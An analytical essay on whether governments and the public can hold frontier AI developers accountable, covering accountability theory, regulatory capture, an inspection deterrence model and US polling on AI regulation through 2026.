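# Are governments and the public ready to oversee the development of artificial general intelligence?

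## The complaint and what accountability requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The definition is loose. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the research literature, lists a dozen overlapping terms for advanced AI, from "strong AI" to "superintelligence". A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AGI. People who study these companies call them frontier developers because they train the most capable current general-purpose models. Oversight of a frontier developer means somebody outside the company checks what it does and can hold it accountable for the results. Critics say governments and the public are not ready to do this because they lack expertise, information and attention.

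Ozzie Gooen (2021) made an early version of the complaint in *Why don't governments seem to mind*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He wrote that companies were announcing that they meant to build AGI and governments were treating them like any other exciting AI company, even though a firm with a big enough lead might be able to hack into government weapons systems or dominate vital parts of the economy. He would expect people to notice if a company announced that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, but he heard "crickets" about AGI. He described the post as quickly written and uncertain, and said he was no expert on policy.

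The nuclear comparison captures the stakes of AGI better than the strength of the evidence. Everybody knows that nuclear weapons work, but in 2021 very few people outside the companies and the forum believed that AGI was near, and governments have little reason to police a threat they don't believe in.

Commenters gave Gooen three replies: the companies were ridiculously overconfident, governments were incompetent, and AGI would arrive gradually without giving any one company a dominant lead. If the companies are overconfident, there is not much to oversee and governments are right to be unconcerned. If governments are incompetent, the complaint is correct and incompetence explains the neglect. If AGI arrives gradually, governments have more time, but they would still have to use it. Gooen answered that many people in the effective altruism movement believed the companies might have a legitimate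 chance within 10 to 50 years, while most of the rest of the world was very sceptical. His own view was somewhere in between. He added that government neglect could end quickly, particularly in the United States.

In one of the longer comments, Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, thought governments already cared about near-term AI roughly as much as about clean technology or satellites, and would care more as powerful AI came closer, as they had with nuclear energy and biotechnology. David Manheim objected to the word "governments". He wrote that a defence department that notices something alarming at a private company is not allowed to publicly interfere in domestic business, and that the FBI can only enforce laws that exist. On his account, an official could understand the problem and still have no lawful way to act on it.

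Nearly three years later, a similar complaint came from inside the industry. According to Fortune (2024), Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, where he had advised the executives and the board on readiness for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether they were all on track to be ready in time as a separate question, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turn out to be. By "ready for AGI" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, with no single point at which readiness is complete.

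Brundage's judgment of OpenAI carries weight because he had seen the company from the inside, but his view of the rest of the world is an informed opinion unsupported by measurement. According to his Lawfare contributor profile, *Miles Brundage*, he went on to found the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, so he also has a professional interest in outside checking.

Brundage's statement covers two kinds of unreadiness. One is about managing powerful AI, which for him includes regulating OpenAI and its rivals. The other is economic. He worried about people who want work and cannot find it and about how governments should tax a heavily automated economy, and he thought societies were unprepared for a time when nobody has to work for a living. A country could be ready in one way but not the other. It could, for example, have a plan for unemployment but no idea what its AI companies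 were testing. The complaint about accountability concerns only the first kind, oversight of AI.

The US government is at least paying more attention to AI, though it can do that without overseeing anyone who develops it. When a forum commenter asked Gooen what it would look like if the government did mind, his list included politicians talking about AGI in public, early legislation, agency reports on possible scenarios and government jobs for people who understood the subject. Another commenter noticed that the government's site ai.gov did not mention AGI. By October 2026 the White House had a website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, about "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI, and Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force that would report directly to him. But the website presents the subject as a race that America intends to win, and the Hindustan Times'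 *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

### What it means to hold someone to account

Whether the complaint is right depends on what accountability would involve, and the word is hard to define. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had public officials and agencies in mind, but his definition does not require the actor to be a public body.

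In a restaurant inspection, the restaurant is the actor and the food inspector is the forum. The owner has to provide an explanation, which means letting the inspector into the kitchen and showing the fridge's temperature log. The inspector reads nine degrees on the thermometer and asks why. The owner says that a delivery kept the door open, but the inspector finds nine degrees in the log for the three previous nights as well, and asks again. The inspector then makes a judgement based on the food code. If the limit is five degrees, the fridge fails. The consequence might be an order to repair it, a fine, or the closure of the restaurant.

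The definition excludes two things that people often call accountability: transparency and good conduct. A restaurant that posts its fridge temperatures in the window is transparent, but no particular person has to look at them or can demand an explanation. Bovens calls such openness a prerequisite for accountability, not a substitute for it. *Two Concepts of Accountability* also separates accountability as a virtue, a quality of people and organisations that behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call them to account. A restaurant that keeps its kitchen spotless but is never inspected has the virtue without the mechanism. A frontier developer could likewise be praised for its caution without anyone being able to hold it to account.

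Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of a sanction. The sanction need not be imposed, and it can be a ruined reputation or a veto over the actor's decision as well as a fine. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) take the same position on AI. They want developers to record who made each important decision, but they concede that a record that can't change anything provides only "answerability".

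Bovens is less strict about the obligation to explain, which can be informal or even self-imposed, as in his example of a voluntary audit. A company's promise to let outsiders test its models can therefore meet the definition even if no law requires it. The promise fails if the company feels free to give whatever account it likes, or if the company cannot face consequences when the outsiders are dissatisfied.

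Accountability in Bovens's sense mostly concerns past conduct. That works for restaurants because owners expect the inspector and clean their fridges beforehand, and because one bad meal harms only a few tables of customers. But Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that some decisions about AI may have irreversible effects, so an outsider's judgement is useful only if it comes before the decision takes effect. A veto would fit both their argument and Bovens's definition, but it would be harder to exercise well than an inspection, because the overseer would have to judge a system before anyone has seen what it does in the world.

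### Five conditions, five claims

The food inspector can fail in several ways. If the owner may refuse entry, the inspector lacks information. An inspector who gets in but cannot read a temperature log lacks expertise. If the food code sets no limit, there is no standard against which to judge a reading of nine degrees. An inspector who can neither fine nor close the restaurant lacks power. The last failure is more political. The owner of a popular restaurant calls the mayor, who tells the inspector to drop the matter because no voter is watching. The inspector then has the legal power to act but too little public attention to use it.

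These five conditions are based on Bovens's definition, though he does not list them himself. Information and consequences come directly from the definition. Expertise is needed because a forum cannot question an explanation it does not understand, and a standard is needed because it cannot pass judgement with nothing to judge by. Bovens thinks courts offer the clearest form of accountability because they apply detailed legal standards. The attention condition is based on his remark that most inspectors, auditors and ombudsmen have few enforcement powers of their own. They rely on the authority of the minister or parliament they report to, so they can enforce little if that minister or parliament takes no interest.

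Applied to AI, the conditions split one complaint into five claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Condition | The claim about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Outsiders do not know what developers are building, testing and using | An outside body sees models and test results, including for models the company has not released |
| Expertise | Outsiders could not make sense of what they saw | Outside testers find serious faults that the developer missed |
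| Standard | No agreed line separates acceptable conduct from unacceptable | Competent reviewers with the same facts reach the same verdict |
| Power | Nobody outside can make a developer stop, change course or pay | An outside body orders a change and the developer complies |
| Attention | Too few voters and politicians care for anyone to use such power | Officials gain or lose support by how they handle AI companies |

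Gooen's post was almost entirely about attention. The commenters who blamed incompetence were talking mainly about expertise, and Manheim was talking about power. These claims are largely independent, so all of them could be right, or only one. Each can also be true of some countries or companies and not others.

A complete lack of information, or of any possible consequence, ends the accountability relationship, however well the overseer meets the other conditions. Short of that, strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. Bovens notes that ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but still get wrongs put right. A government short of engineers can hire or borrow them. Scoring an overseer on each condition and adding up the marks would therefore be a mistake. Bovens also describes accountability excesses, in which overlapping checks pile up until the organisation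 works worse, so more oversight is not always better.

### The companies and the public bodies

For frontier AI, the actor is normally the company as a whole, because outsiders can rarely tell which employee made which decision. The company's main written account of itself is its safety framework, a document in which it sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model presents them. Much of what an overseer would want to see happens before a model's public release. An overseer who looks only at released products will miss internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, before or without releasing it, for example to write code or help with research.

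Three public bodies come up most often as possible forums. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. By NIST's account, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the present name dates from 2026. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for tests before release. The centre is also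 the industry's main point of contact in government and has the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so it both tests the industry's products and represents its interests.

The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that studies advanced AI so that ministers understand the risks. It works with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to test new systems. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, points out that the institute is not a regulator and does not approve or ban models.

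By contrast, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, for general-purpose models. Only the office may do this, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission says the office can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from companies, and apply sanctions. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

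Two months after that date, Rosenbacke and colleagues judged that for most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". This fairly describes the American and British bodies, which work with developers by agreement. It describes the AI Office less well, because the Office has legal powers. But those powers were only weeks old at the time, and being able to sanction a company afterwards is not the same as being able to stop it beforehand.

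## Theoretical arguments for and against an accountability gap

The EU AI Office has legal powers that the American and British bodies lack, but even a regulator with strong powers can fall behind the companies it oversees. Theorists offer four explanations: developers know more than their overseers, rules come too early or too late, the industry wins over its regulators, and governments rely on laws written for other purposes. Any of these could produce an accountability gap, a mismatch between the harm a developer could cause and the ability of outsiders to make it answer for its conduct.

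### What developers know and overseers don't

A developer always knows more about its models than a government does, which economists call information asymmetry. Once the developer releases a model, outsiders can also learn about it from user complaints, researchers' tests, journalists' investigations and competitors looking for flaws. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signals. Officials then depend on the company to tell them about it.

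Kwon and Casper then explain how this ignorance can stop a law from working. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company's activity before demanding information, judging compliance and enforcing the rules. But whether an AI law applies may depend on how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. The regulator then needs those facts to show that the law applies, but can't demand them until it has done so. One of their examples is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. It would let officials request a developer's code, training data and the model itself, but they would have to know whom to ask. A company could violate the act undetected for years by running a powerful model internally, until an employee blew the whistle or the company released the model.

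This problem is worst with little-known companies. Ball (2025), who opposes a central AI regulator, notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a few firms build frontier models, so they are fairly visible to the law without a big increase in government capacity. Officials can find OpenAI without a register, but they still don't know which models it is currently running.

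Outside testers face a milder version of the same problem. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

Forcing companies to disclose more would help only if somebody could understand what they disclosed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contrasts frontier AI with COMPAS, a sentencing tool in American state courts. Outsiders can't see how COMPAS works because it is a trade secret, so forced disclosure could solve the problem. But a government could hold every file of a frontier model and still be unable to evaluate it. Ball also observes that even researchers do not fully understand how these systems work.

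### Too early or too late

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing course is difficult.

Early on, lawmakers have trouble even defining what they want to regulate. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* cites the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which revised its official definition of an AI system in November 2023 to keep it relevant. Ball describes a more serious difficulty. Lawmakers tried to single out the most advanced models by setting thresholds, chiefly for the computing power used to train them. Developers then found they could greatly improve a model with further training after the main run. Many thresholds would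 have missed the resulting "reasoning" models, though they were plainly at the frontier.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe what happens when governments act late. The United States never dealt with the problems in the markets AI now depends on, such as cloud computing, search engines and app stores. A few very large companies came to dominate these markets and are now among the biggest investors, suppliers and customers of the AI developer Anthropic. Anyone who wants to regulate AI today also has to deal with these companies.

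Opponents of early rules reply that waiting is valuable. Rinehart (2025) borrows this idea from finance in *The Value of Waiting*. The International Center for Law & Economics calls it "option value" in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, meaning that a government that waits can gather evidence before it imposes costs it cannot reverse.

A hypothetical example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a rule costs the economy $10 billion and would prevent $30 billion of harm if AI turns out to be dangerous, which has a 50% chance of happening. Passing the rule now is worth $5 billion on average (half of $30 billion, minus $10 billion). If the government instead waits a year to learn whether AI is dangerous, it passes the rule only if the danger is real. Say the late rule prevents $26 billion of harm, because some harm has already happened. Waiting is then worth $8 billion on average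 (half of the $16 billion net benefit), so the government should wait. But if the industry uses that year to become powerful enough to weaken the rule, so that it prevents only $13 billion of harm, waiting is worth just $1.5 billion (half of $3 billion), and the government should have acted at once. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the government can still act effectively later, which Collingridge doubted.

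### Capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it doesn't require bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation usually ends up this way, and *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies his theory to AI. A rule about testing might matter enormously to a developer and hardly at all to any one voter, so only the developer lobbies over it. The problem gets worse when officials realise that they don't understand the technology and ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies. The companies then recommend their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that rivals with less money or different designs will struggle to meet it.

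Dickinson fears that industry pressure produces rules that suit the big companies. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026), who has worked on safety regulation for 25 years, fears that the same pressure leaves almost no rules. She writes that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to gut Colorado's AI Act, which lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments. The two writers would disagree about the remedy, but they describe the same process. It is hard to prove in any single case, because an official may adopt a company's proposal on its merits rather than under pressure.

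Overseers that rely on voluntary agreements, as the American and British testing bodies do, seem especially vulnerable because a company that dislikes their questions can stop cooperating.

### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart contribute the idea of regulatory debt, which governments build up when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws that suit the new technology. The phrase adapts "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for shortcuts that let a team finish software on time but slow later changes. Ramzanali is a former deputy director of the White House science office, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech*. He and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency.

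Their main example is privacy. In 1973 a government advisory committee proposed that there should be no secret databases, that people should be able to see and correct their records, and that nobody should use data for anything but its original purpose. Congress wrote these principles into a 1974 law that bound federal agencies but not companies. After that it legislated one sector or scandal at a time. For example, a 1988 law protects video rental records because a reporter had obtained a Supreme Court nominee's. When the internet became commercial in the 1990s, no general privacy law covered companies, so the Federal Trade Commission stepped in, using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices.

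Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same habit in AI policy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers, and Anthropic had to temporarily withdraw its newest models. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign actors who shouldn't have them, and they include no test of whether a model is safe. Within weeks, officials lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. The old law gave the government power over a developer, but an informal deal gives other developers no published standard to follow.

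The word "debt" implies that problems compound. The privacy example shows gaps in the law, but it doesn't show that each narrow statute made a general one harder to pass. The word also doesn't fit an old law that works. Ramzanali and Lenhart's main dispute with their opponents is over whether the old laws work.

### A simple inspection model

Economists have used a simple model of inspection, in one form or another, since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Suppose a developer gains *g* by skipping a safeguard. The overseer inspects with probability *p*. If it inspects, it detects the breach with probability *d*, and if it detects the breach, it imposes a penalty *F*. On average the developer loses *p* × *d* × *F* by skipping the safeguard, so a developer that cares only about money will comply when

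*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*.

A hypothetical developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model without a round of safety tests. The overseer inspects half of all releases (*p* = 0.5) and has a 40% chance of noticing when tests are missing from a release it inspects (*d* = 0.4). The developer therefore has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, and the penalty must be at least $250 million to deter it, because a fifth of that is $50 million. With a fine of $200 million, the developer would expect to lose only $40 million and would skip the tests.

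| Situation | *p* | *d* | Smallest penalty that makes compliance pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.4 | $250 million |
| A bigger budget: the overseer inspects every release | 1.0 | 0.4 | $125 million |
| More expertise: inspectors notice 80% of breaches | 0.5 | 0.8 | $125 million |
| Both improvements | 1.0 | 0.8 | $62.5 million |
| A budget cut: the overseer inspects one release in ten | 0.1 | 0.4 | $1.25 billion |

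A bigger budget pays for more inspections, which raises *p*, and expertise raises *d*. The law limits *F*, and neither money nor skill can compensate for a penalty smaller than *g*. Even an overseer that inspects everything and misses nothing would need to impose a penalty of at least $50 million in this example. An extra ten percentage points reduces the necessary penalty more when added to the lower of *p* and *d*. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts it to about $208 million, while raising *d* from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts it to $200 million.

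The same formula can account for secrecy and politics. Internal deployment lowers *p*, because overseers can't inspect a model they don't know exists. Regulatory capture and public indifference make the overseer less likely to impose a penalty after finding a violation. If the developer in the starting case thinks the overseer has only a 50% chance of imposing it, the penalty has to double to $500 million.

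### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing an AI system carries a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster and that a $50 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so for society the safeguard is well worth the price. But a company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $20 million. That is less than the price of the safeguard, so the company skips it. A court award of the full $100 billion in damages wouldn't change this decision, because the company couldn't pay it. An overseer that checks for the safeguard before release has a better chance of changing the decision, because the company could pay the $250 million fine in the earlier example.

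The model also assumes that everybody knows what a breach is. Kwon and Casper note that the frontier AI laws in California and New York cover models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. They also describe a model that a company trains a little further every day and connects to new tools. If the company sets its own test for what counts as a significant change, it can call every step minor, even though the steps add up to a very different system. A skilled inspector might see how the company uses and changes its models and still have no breach to report.

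Damage to a developer's reputation is a further penalty. If exposure would cost the developer $150 million in lost business, a fine of $100 million would be enough in the starting case. Kwon and Casper think public scrutiny partly serves as such a penalty for released products, since companies often make real improvements when problems become visible. Public scrutiny can't have this effect on a model the public has never heard of.

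Competition can also make *g* much larger than the cost of the tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. If that place is worth $5 billion, the overseer in the starting case would need a penalty of $25 billion. A rule that delays every competitor equally would reduce the problem, because no company would fall behind its rivals by obeying it.

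### Whether existing law is enough

People who oppose new AI oversight often agree that regulators are ignorant and open to capture. They conclude that governments should do less.

Dickinson makes the fullest case against an accountability gap. He argues that people greet a new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, a pattern he traces from the printing press through elevators and comic books to ChatGPT. In his view, much older law already covers most of the harm. For example, an online shop that shows customers a fake countdown timer is deceiving them, which was illegal long before the internet. Courts can apply the general rules on fraud, negligence and contract to AI case by case, once they have real facts. Because these rules apply to everyone, no lobby can renegotiate them for its own industry. Markets can handle lesser annoyances, since customers can go elsewhere. The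 International Center for Law & Economics likewise recommends applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence accumulates.

Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues reply in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that general principles are not enough for AI because it is opaque, acts autonomously and creates risks that affect whole systems. In the fake timer case, a customer can discover that the timer was fake, knows which shop to sue and has lost a sum that the shop can repay. But if a model that a company ran in secret harms someone, the victim may not know where the harm came from, and the company may not have enough money to pay for it.

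Even Ball thinks a free society has a legitimate interest in limiting catastrophic misuse of new technology, and that policing illegal uses of AI will not be enough. He proposes that private bodies supervised by government certify developers that volunteer. Dickinson is persuasive about ordinary consumer harm, but his approach offers much less protection against a rare disaster.

### Ignorant regulators and protected incumbents

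Dickinson's second argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To write good rules for self-driving cars, officials would need to know how the sensors work, how people in each town drive, how much risk they accept and what they would give up for convenience. That knowledge is scattered among millions of people, some of whom don't know their own preferences until they have to choose. Dickinson adds that after at least a century of interest, scientists still can't say whether moderate drinking is good or bad for us, and he asks what hope there is of writing wise laws about generative AI. Legislatures rarely correct a guess once they have made it law. The Cato Institute (2025) adds that rules stop some products from ever appearing, a loss that nobody sees.

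To capture part of this worry in the inspection model, suppose a confused inspector also punishes companies that did nothing wrong, with probability *e*. Obeying the rules no longer fully protects a developer, so compliance pays only when *p* × (*d* − *e*) × *F* ≥ *g*. If *e* is 0.1 in the starting case, the necessary penalty rises from $250 million to about $333 million, and innocent companies sometimes have to pay it. If the inspector is as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty, no penalty is large enough to make compliance pay. Raising fines before hiring competent staff could therefore do harm.

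Hayek's argument is much stronger against rules about what to build than against a duty to show test results. An official can read test results without knowing what millions of people want from AI, and may learn from them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against most restrictions on what companies may release, but they list transparency requirements and auditing among the measures they and their opponents agree on.

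A related objection is that heavy oversight protects established companies. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for a giant company, but it would cost a start-up with $20 million a quarter of its money. Ball adds that as the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the largest models today will eventually cover those of smaller firms. He proposes regulating the leading companies themselves instead of models above a certain size.

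Ramzanali and Lenhart respond that leaving markets alone can also produce giants. From the Carter administration onwards, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, railroads, banking and other industries, many of which consolidated into oligopolies. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that AI companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and argues that their later conduct proved the promise fickle. If strict rules reliably helped the biggest developers, those companies would probably keep asking for them. They may instead want weak rules that replace stricter ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden state laws on disclosure and evaluation and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Whether a rule protects incumbents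 seems to depend more on who wrote it than on how strict it is.

### China

Opponents also argue that a country that restrains its own developers lets its rivals take the lead. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to slow down but accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can go. A country that slows down alone faces the same incentives as a company that pauses alone, because it takes on all the disadvantages of slowing down and is still exposed to the danger from everybody else.

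MacCleery calls competition with China a "perpetual excuse" that the industry also uses against privacy rules and basic accountability checks. She has a point, because the argument is that oversight slows development, and some kinds of oversight hardly do. Handing test results to a government office doesn't take months. The objection is serious for licences and vetoes, which might.

Rivals can sometimes agree to check each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But missiles are much easier to count than AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and that adversaries can match the most capable models within months. That makes American restrictions less useful, but it also means an American lead won't last long with or without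 them.

### Whether AI will spread slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the most optimistic reason for thinking that ordinary institutions can cope. It distinguishes inventing new AI methods from building products with them and getting people to use those products. Invention can be fast, but safety checks, habits and the way organisations work slow the other two. Factories needed almost 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so governments will have decades to respond if deployment takes that long.

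They support regulating new high-stakes uses of AI, writing that "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed.

The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI system, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It expects AI companies, the government and the military to matter most, and the companies need nobody's permission to use their own models. The reply is strong on internal deployment, because a developer that uses its newest model to build the next one has already deployed it. The study of doctors is weaker evidence,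 because doctors could ask a chatbot for a second opinion and still use AI for only the small share of working hours that Narayanan and Kapoor report.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. Against such attacks they rely on resilience, meaning better defences throughout society, such as helping hospitals find security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have made it much harder for the American government to deliver these. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee.

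### What theory can and cannot settle

In the inspection model, *p*, *d* and *F* are multiplied together, so an overseer with no information or no power gets nothing from its other strengths. The opponents of regulation add that giving an inspector more power will make things worse unless the inspector can recognise compliance as well as breaches.

We can't calculate the size of the accountability gap from the model. If *p* and *d* are both 0.9, a fine of about $62 million is enough to deter the hypothetical developer from skipping a safeguard. If both are 0.1, the fine has to be $5 billion. None of these writers has measured either number for a real developer, and only the developer knows what it would gain by skipping a safeguard.

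## What surveys and elections show about the public and lawmakers

Pollsters have measured public opinion about AI many times. Public opinion matters because an overseer with voters' support is more likely to impose a penalty when it finds a violation. But people can want AI to be overseen while knowing little about it or caring more about other issues.

### Wanting rules, doubting the government

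In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, 62% of the public and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*). Pew surveyed over 5,400 adults and more than 1,000 experts, according to The National CIO Review's *Report Reveals Experts and Public See the AI Future Differently*. Experts at universities and private companies had similar views of the government, so the industry's dislike of regulators probably doesn't explain the experts' answers.

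Both the experts and the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Despite their knowledge of AI, the experts were more often unsure, at 21% compared with 16% of the public.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 67% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, slightly more than in Pew's earlier survey. Among Republicans the share fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so many people seem to have been judging the president rather than the government's ability to regulate AI. But party loyalty doesn't explain all of the doubt, since 54% of Democrats lacked confidence under Biden and 61% of Republicans lacked it under Trump.

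People who doubt the government still want it to do more about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

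### Two popular statistics

In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer such rules, and 11% were unsure. The majority included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also put support for keeping AI safety rules at four in five Americans.

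The statistic is accurate but easy to overinterpret. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to maintain. It also combined AI safety and data security in one question, so somebody who worries only about leaked bank details would choose the same answer as somebody who worries about losing control of AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Gallup also found that 79% of its respondents thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

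CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same mix of wishes in a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The government can satisfy both wishes only if the United States has a comfortable lead or China slows down too.

Wiblin also says that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and just 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Several pollsters asked about this in 2026, including Pew in February and YouGov in May, for The Economist (YouGov, 2026), and again in July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's September results, and *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports those of a January Fox News poll.

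| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (RealClearPolling) | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

None of these polls found a split of 67% to 2%. Pew's report gives 67% as the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, so somebody may have mixed up the two questions. The mistake hardly matters, because in every poll far more people think AI is moving too fast than too slowly.

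### How the question changes the answer

The share of people who told YouGov "too quickly" fell from 71% in May to 63% in July, but it may have fallen only because YouGov made it easier to say "not sure" in July. The three answers in May add up to 100%, while 11% of people in July gave none of the three. Leaving those people out, 71% said "too quickly" in July (63 divided by 89), the same as in May.

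Majorities are even bigger when a question offers only two answers. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant making mistakes. Few people will choose an answer that accepts mistakes, and people who are content with the present pace have no answer that fits their view, so they probably pick the one that sounds responsible.

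Two polls from 2023 show how much the choice of answers matters. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that when people could say the pace was fine, 49% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 30% said the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. The same year, a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,001 voters whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Campaigners for and against slowing AI down could each accurately cite one of these polls.

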